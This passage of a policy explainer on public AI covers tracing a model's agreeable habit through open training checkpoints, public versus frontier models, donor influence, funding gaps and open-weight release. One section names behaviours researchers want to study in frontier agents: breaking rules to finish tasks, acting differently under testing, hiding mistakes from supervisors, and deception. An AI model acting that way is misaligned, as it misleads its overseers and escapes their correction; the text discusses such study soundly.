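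With an open-weight model, she can run the same test and also examine the activations, either on rented chips or through the Fabric. She might find a pattern that appears just before the model agrees, suppress it, and check whether the model stops agreeing. If the developer has published both the base model and the finished assistant, she can also check whether the habit was already there before post-training. She still cannot tell when during the original training it began, or which texts caused it.

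With Prelude, she can also look for the point in training when the habit appeared. OpenEuroLLM saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, or about every 20 billion tokens, for a total of nearly 500. Prelude cannot chat, but she can give it the start of a written dialogue and see whether it continues with agreement. If the habit appears once and then stays, she can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the run in which nothing changed, and repeat. After about nine tests, she has two neighbouring checkpoints, one without the habit and one with it.

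Between those checkpoints, the model trained on about 4.9 million passages of up to 4,096 tokens each. She should be able to use the published data and settings to identify these passages and search them for, say, a batch of customer-service transcripts. Finding such a batch would not prove that it caused the habit, but she can test that by repeating the 2,400 steps from the earlier checkpoint without the transcripts.

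The rerun is affordable. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this stretch needs about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about 760 hours, costing about $2,250 at November's price, and eight would finish in four days. She should also run a comparison with the transcripts left in, because the downloadable checkpoints lack the optimiser's running averages, which guide each training step, so even an unchanged rerun will differ slightly from the original. Both runs would cost about $4,500, which a NAIRR or AI Factory grant could easily cover.

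Her experiment could fail for reasons that more compute would not fix. The habit might grow gradually, with no clear starting point. It might begin in the final phase, for which OpenEuroLLM has not yet released the data. It might also arise mostly in post-training, when people reward answers they like. She would then need a fully open model whose developers have published that stage too.

### Questions that need a frontier model

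Public models are much less useful for studying the newest AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and use other software to do so. Prelude cannot use tools, so researchers cannot learn from it whether a frontier agent breaks rules to finish a job, behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, or hides mistakes from its supervisors. Apertus can use tools, but Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Researchers also cannot use either model to check whether a company's own filters and monitoring work, because these are part of the company's private system.

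Researchers can still use public models to develop methods. If a technique for detecting deception fails on a small model whose training they know completely, they have good reason to doubt it will work on a large one. Success on the small model is weaker evidence, since the larger model may have abilities that make the technique fail. To find out, they need to test it on the frontier model itself, and they currently depend on the company or a government to arrange access. NAIRR provides access to such models mainly through donated credits. Like the student using the API, researchers with these credits can query the models but not inspect their internals.

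### How independent is the access?

Companies that donate resources can influence research by choosing which subjects to support, even when those subjects are worthwhile and the companies don't interfere in any project. OpenAI reserved its $1 million for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, and Anthropic reserved its access for climate research. A researcher who wants to publish an unflattering study of a donor's model may also worry about losing the credits, even if nobody has threatened to withdraw them.

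In 2021, while officials were still designing NAIRR, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, warned that a national resource built on commercial clouds would extend the big companies' control over research in the name of making AI more democratic. Sitaraman and Parek describe similar criticism that the pilot may strengthen the dominant cloud providers by bringing them new users. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, worries that public compute can become a subsidy for dominant suppliers unless governments decide what it is for and attach conditions to it.

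Defenders answer that the partnership achieves what neither side could alone. NSF argues that NAIRR supports early, risky research long before it is commercially viable, and that working with companies keeps researchers close to fast-changing technology. Speed is also an advantage, since the pilot was helping researchers within months, while a new supercomputer takes years to build. Without donated compute, many of the 800 projects would probably have had very little. This justifies starting with donations, but is a weaker argument for relying on them in a permanent programme.

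Public ownership of the machines would remove some of this dependence. India's government offers access to more than 18,000 chips, but ten companies own and supply them, and the discounted rates initially last 36 months. A state that buys its own computer still pays a chip company, but the seller cannot take the machine back or decide what researchers study on it. Governments can also choose suppliers with future competition in mind. Sitaraman and Parek report that the designers of Britain's Dawn chose Intel chips partly because Intel's open-source programming tools also work with other makers' hardware, while Nvidia's tools tie users to Nvidia hardware. Isambard-AI, the larger British machine, does use Nvidia chips, however.

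Open models can depend on company money too. The Allen Institute for AI is building fully open models for science with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia, according to NSF. Nvidia supplies slightly more than half the budget of a flagship public project. Researchers are still less dependent on company support than they are with cloud credits, which run out, because they can keep using models that have been published.

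NSF is funding a large public machine, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which is meant to provide computing power for NAIRR's users. NSF has requested $81.45 million for it in 2027, when it expects to complete construction. The facility will also run on Nvidia chips, but a public university will operate it.

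## Can a public option compete with the frontier labs?

Public bodies have trained models that researchers can study in unusual detail, but none that rivals the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. How much this matters depends on what a public option is for. Some advocates want it to match the frontier labs. Others want a decent public service that private companies must beat on price or conduct to win customers. Others care mainly about research and other work that the market neglects, and would not mind if the public option never competed for customers.

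### Matching the best models

The most ambitious plan, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), would combine the separate national efforts of middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the UK into one "Public AI Company". In the late 1960s, European governments saw their aircraft makers were each too small to compete with Boeing, so France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, pooled their money and expertise in Airbus. Under the AI plan, member countries would train base models jointly, share compute and sell access through a single service. Each would contribute a national laboratory or company, such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center or France's Mistral, then adapt the shared models to its own language and run them in its own data centres.

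In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) also argue that a partnership of "bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) adds that an Airbus for AI should give its base models away, which raises the question of who would pay for the next ones. *Airbus for AI* suggests that member countries could run their part as a public utility. A regulator would let the utility earn a fixed return on its data centres in exchange for offering everyone affordable access. A water company can recover the cost of a pipe over decades, but models go out of date so fast that the utility might have only two or three years to recover the cost of one.

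Tan and colleagues list other ways in which AI differs from aircraft. Airbus had few customers, many of them national airlines, so governments could help secure orders. AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people, who can switch to another product in minutes. New airliners took many years to develop, while AI companies release new models every few months. Start-ups can also download some AI models for free, while aircraft start-ups in 1965 had no free equivalent.

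Even a good model may not attract users. In mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country. The proposal therefore starts with a few laboratories that build demand for existing open models before they train their own. A team of ten could produce a prototype in three months with about $150,000 of compute. This would be a cheap test of whether the laboratories can work together, but not of whether their governments would later pay for a frontier model.

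### Setting a baseline

Sanders and Schneier want a public model that sets a "competitive baseline" for private ones, and they compare it to a public option in health insurance. The comparison works only if the products are similar. A public insurer can pay for the same operation as a private one, so customers can choose on price. A lower price doesn't help users if the public model can't do what they need.

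Pricing public AI low would also change little now, because commercial hosts already sell access to open-weight models cheaply. The Contrarian's *How to build AI for democracy* describes a baseline for "transparency, availability, and responsiveness", which seems more promising than competing on price. Apertus shows that developers can publish their training data, respect copyright and still produce a usable model. Even if few people use Apertus, it weakens any company's claim that it cannot do the same. Governments could add to the pressure by requiring the same standards of the AI they buy.

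The Bertelsmann Stiftung and Open Future, a European think tank, support a plan between a baseline and a full challenge to the frontier labs. The Bertelsmann Stiftung wants to guarantee that at least one open model is comparable to the state of the art and that public institutions can develop and work with it. Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* calls this a "capstone model" and places it beside smaller, specialised ones. The aim is more to preserve the skill of building such models outside the companies than to take their customers. Open Future's *European Public AI Policy Brief* recommends a similar two-track approach for the EU. But a capstone that matched the best closed models would cost as much as a frontier lab's model. According to the white paper, governments will probably need private partners to pay for the compute.

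### The spending gap

Current AI's $400 million in commitments is small compared with what the largest technology companies spend. For 2026 alone, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together, that is as much as $740 billion, or about $84 million an hour. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend an amount equal to the funding for various public projects. The funding figures come from *Airbus for AI*, except for Current AI's total.

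| Sum | What it represents | Time the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | A typical new public model | 21 minutes |
| $400 million | Commitments to Current AI | 5 hours |
| $500 million | A new public data centre | 6 hours |
| $2 billion | A leading frontier model | 24 hours |
| $18 billion | Public AI infrastructure commitments in G7 countries, 2024–25 | 9 days |

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because capital spending covers far more than training models. It also pays for the data centres that run models for users and for the cloud computing that the companies rent to other businesses. Amazon's figure includes warehouses too. If a leading model costs $2 billion, the G7 countries had already committed enough money to pay for several, though they committed it to separate national projects.

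However, a frontier lab cannot stop after one model. The white paper reports that spending on training runs has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, and a public laboratory took two years to deliver a model, a frontier training run would then cost about six times as much as when the laboratory started. To keep up, the laboratory would need a budget that grew every year, which legislatures rarely promise.

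### Staff and speed

In *A critique of the call for public AI* (October 2024), Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI infrastructure business, argues that staffing is the biggest obstacle. He was responding to *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), a Vanderbilt paper that calls for the US government to own and run its own data centres and models. Sitaraman and Pascal expect "mission-driven" public employees to cost less than contractors. Lockwood replies that affordable AI experts do not exist. To compete with industry, he says, the government would have to pay some experts more than the president earns, and also offer a clear mission and a workplace that rewards its best people.

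Lockwood also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. A company's shareholders do not tolerate its chips sitting idle for a few weeks, because the company loses a great deal of money. The National Science Foundation, for example, still has no settled budget for 2027.

He would rather build on partnerships that already work. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation pay for national supercomputers, contractors run them, and companies such as IBM and HPE build them. This is an argument against the Vanderbilt paper's requirement of public operation, but hardly against public AI in general. Mozilla and the Public AI Network would accept a publicly funded machine with a private operator, although the Network would want the public to have ultimate control.

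Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in the Washington Examiner in June 2026 that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". He argued that the government would have to buy scarce chips and hire scarce engineers at prices set by the richest companies in history. Politicians would fight over where to put the data centres, and might insist on union labour or American-made equipment. Whoever held power could also influence which newspapers the model drew on.

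Disputes over where to build don't have to stop a project. New York chose Buffalo for Empire AI partly for regional reasons, and the machine is running. Political bias is a more serious worry, and a good reason to put a public model under an independent body and publish its training data.

Nighohossian's other main example is Healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which failed at its launch in 2013. Sitaraman and Pascal draw the opposite conclusion from the same failure. They attribute it to the government relying on contractors while having too few experts of its own to supervise them. They accept that public AI would require the government to hire many more technical staff, and consider this an advantage.

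*If open source is to win, it must go public* cites public successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope in response to the charge that public AI would be inefficient and easy for special interests to capture. It adds that public AI need not mean government alone, and points to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and W3C, the body that sets web standards, as institutions that resist capture.

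These examples show that public institutions can manage difficult technology over decades. They are weaker evidence that a public institution can outperform companies already selling the same thing. GPS had no commercial rival when the US military built it, there is no market for particle collisions, and W3C writes standards instead of products. Lockwood makes a similar point about the moon landing, arguing that the American state innovates best where there is no profit. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) compares public AI to building a second railway network beside the first, whereas governments have usually only subsidised branch lines to remote places.

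*Airbus for AI* has the same lead author as the paper that praises CERN, but it argues that a "CERN for AI" would not be competitive with frontier labs. Research consortia, it says, lack access to capital and have the wrong incentives for making products. It considers Airbus a better precedent because Airbus took on an established commercial rival and survived. But it also mentions European projects that went badly, such as the battery maker Northvolt and the cloud project Gaia-X. It therefore recommends having no permanent national quotas and planning in advance how to shut the proposed company down if it fails.

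### How far behind are public models?

In March 2026, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* that Apertus was "roughly a year or two behind" the major corporate models. They called this "more than adequate for the vast majority of applications" but cited no benchmark, and their estimate predates Apertus 1.5. In June they conceded that Apertus "doesn't seriously compete" with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance tests. *If open source is to win, it must go public* likewise describes OpenEuroLLM's models as "still unremarkable", though it appeared before the consortium released Prelude.

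A model a year or two old is good enough to translate government documents or search parliamentary transcripts, as Apertus already does. It is much less useful as an agent that has to work alone for hours, because a small difference in reliability at each step can decide whether it finishes the job. What counts as adequate also changes as people find new uses for better models.

Public models face stiffer competition from companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, than from closed ones. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months. If both estimates are about right, Apertus was between eight and twenty months behind the best open-weight models.

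A government that wants a capable assistant could adapt a company's weights instead of training its own model. The Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that developers shared more than 500 modified versions of DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025. The American company Perplexity released a version with the Chinese censorship removed. Even *Airbus for AI* says that good-enough open models already exist and proposes starting with them.

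A public body that adapts DeepSeek's weights still cannot show that the training data was legal, or count on DeepSeek to release the weights of its next model. Training a public model from scratch makes sense where those limits matter, for research that needs the training data, and for languages that companies serve badly. It is hard to see why the public should pay to build a general chatbot from scratch when it can already download one.

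### Should a public lab release a frontier model?

If a public laboratory reached the frontier, its commitment to openness would create a safety problem. A company that hosts its model can filter dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did under the June 2026 export controls. A laboratory could do none of this once it had published the weights, and attackers could retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

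Supporters of open weights point out that secrecy also has drawbacks. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the United States should not outsource the foundations of its security. It suggested government-led models or open-weight models designed for defence, and said officials should value transparency and the ability to modify a system over convenience. Restricting one model may also achieve little if other models can do the same things, as Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 restriction suggested.

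Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different models. Better weights than Apertus's are already free, so publishing it gives attackers almost nothing and is an easy decision. A public model that was better than every open-weight model would give attackers new abilities that nobody could take back. The case for immediate release would therefore weaken as a public laboratory got closer to the frontier.

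A public laboratory could compromise by hosting its best model under safeguards, giving outside researchers supervised access to the model's internals, and publishing the weights once comparable ones were free elsewhere. At the current lag, that might delay publication by only a few months. The delay would protect people only if the laboratory were willing to extend it when companies became more cautious.

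Sitaraman and Pascal explicitly set aside the debate over open and closed models, but their safety argument relies on considerable secrecy. They want the government to have frontier models so that public employees and independent researchers can test their safety. If a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, they would prefer that accountable officials in a classified facility discovered it. Lockwood replies that companies guard their training facilities at least as well, and that building a rival frontier model just to inspect it is "not tractable". A classified model would also fail the Public AI Network's test of public access, so advocates who want a public frontier lab for safety and those who want one for openness want different institutions.

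### The case for research infrastructure

Dean Ball, a policy writer, describes himself as a classical liberal and opposed California's first major AI safety bill, but he wants the government to pay for research computing. He explained why in Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* in early 2024. Stanford then had several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. The top laboratories had already tried most of the ideas academics were testing, often on a larger scale, and were publishing less of what they learned. Ball argues that making models follow human values and understanding how they work are unsolved scientific problems that need as many researchers as possible, and that universities have such researchers but lack the computing power they need.

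He prefers a federal programme to state ones such as California's CalCompute. States would favour their own universities and bid against each other for scarce chips. Most also have little experience running large supercomputers, which the federal government has done for years. He supported the National AI Research Resource's use of donated and subsidised cloud computing as a start, but thought a publicly owned system would be cheaper in the long run than renting from Amazon or Microsoft.

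The task force that planned the resource put its full cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. That would rent nearly 17,000 H100s all year at the November 2026 price, if all of it went on rental. This is about 5% of the number Meta expected to have in 2024, and far too few to keep up with a frontier lab. But it is more than sixteen times the number OpenEuroLLM used to train Prelude, so researchers could train many models of that size and examine them in detail.

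The main objections to a public frontier lab are much weaker when applied to a public research computer. It does not have to attract customers or outbid OpenAI for its star engineers, and the partnerships Lockwood praises already run such machines. Chips still age quickly and politicians can still argue over where to build it, but scientists can learn a great deal on hardware that is no longer the fastest.
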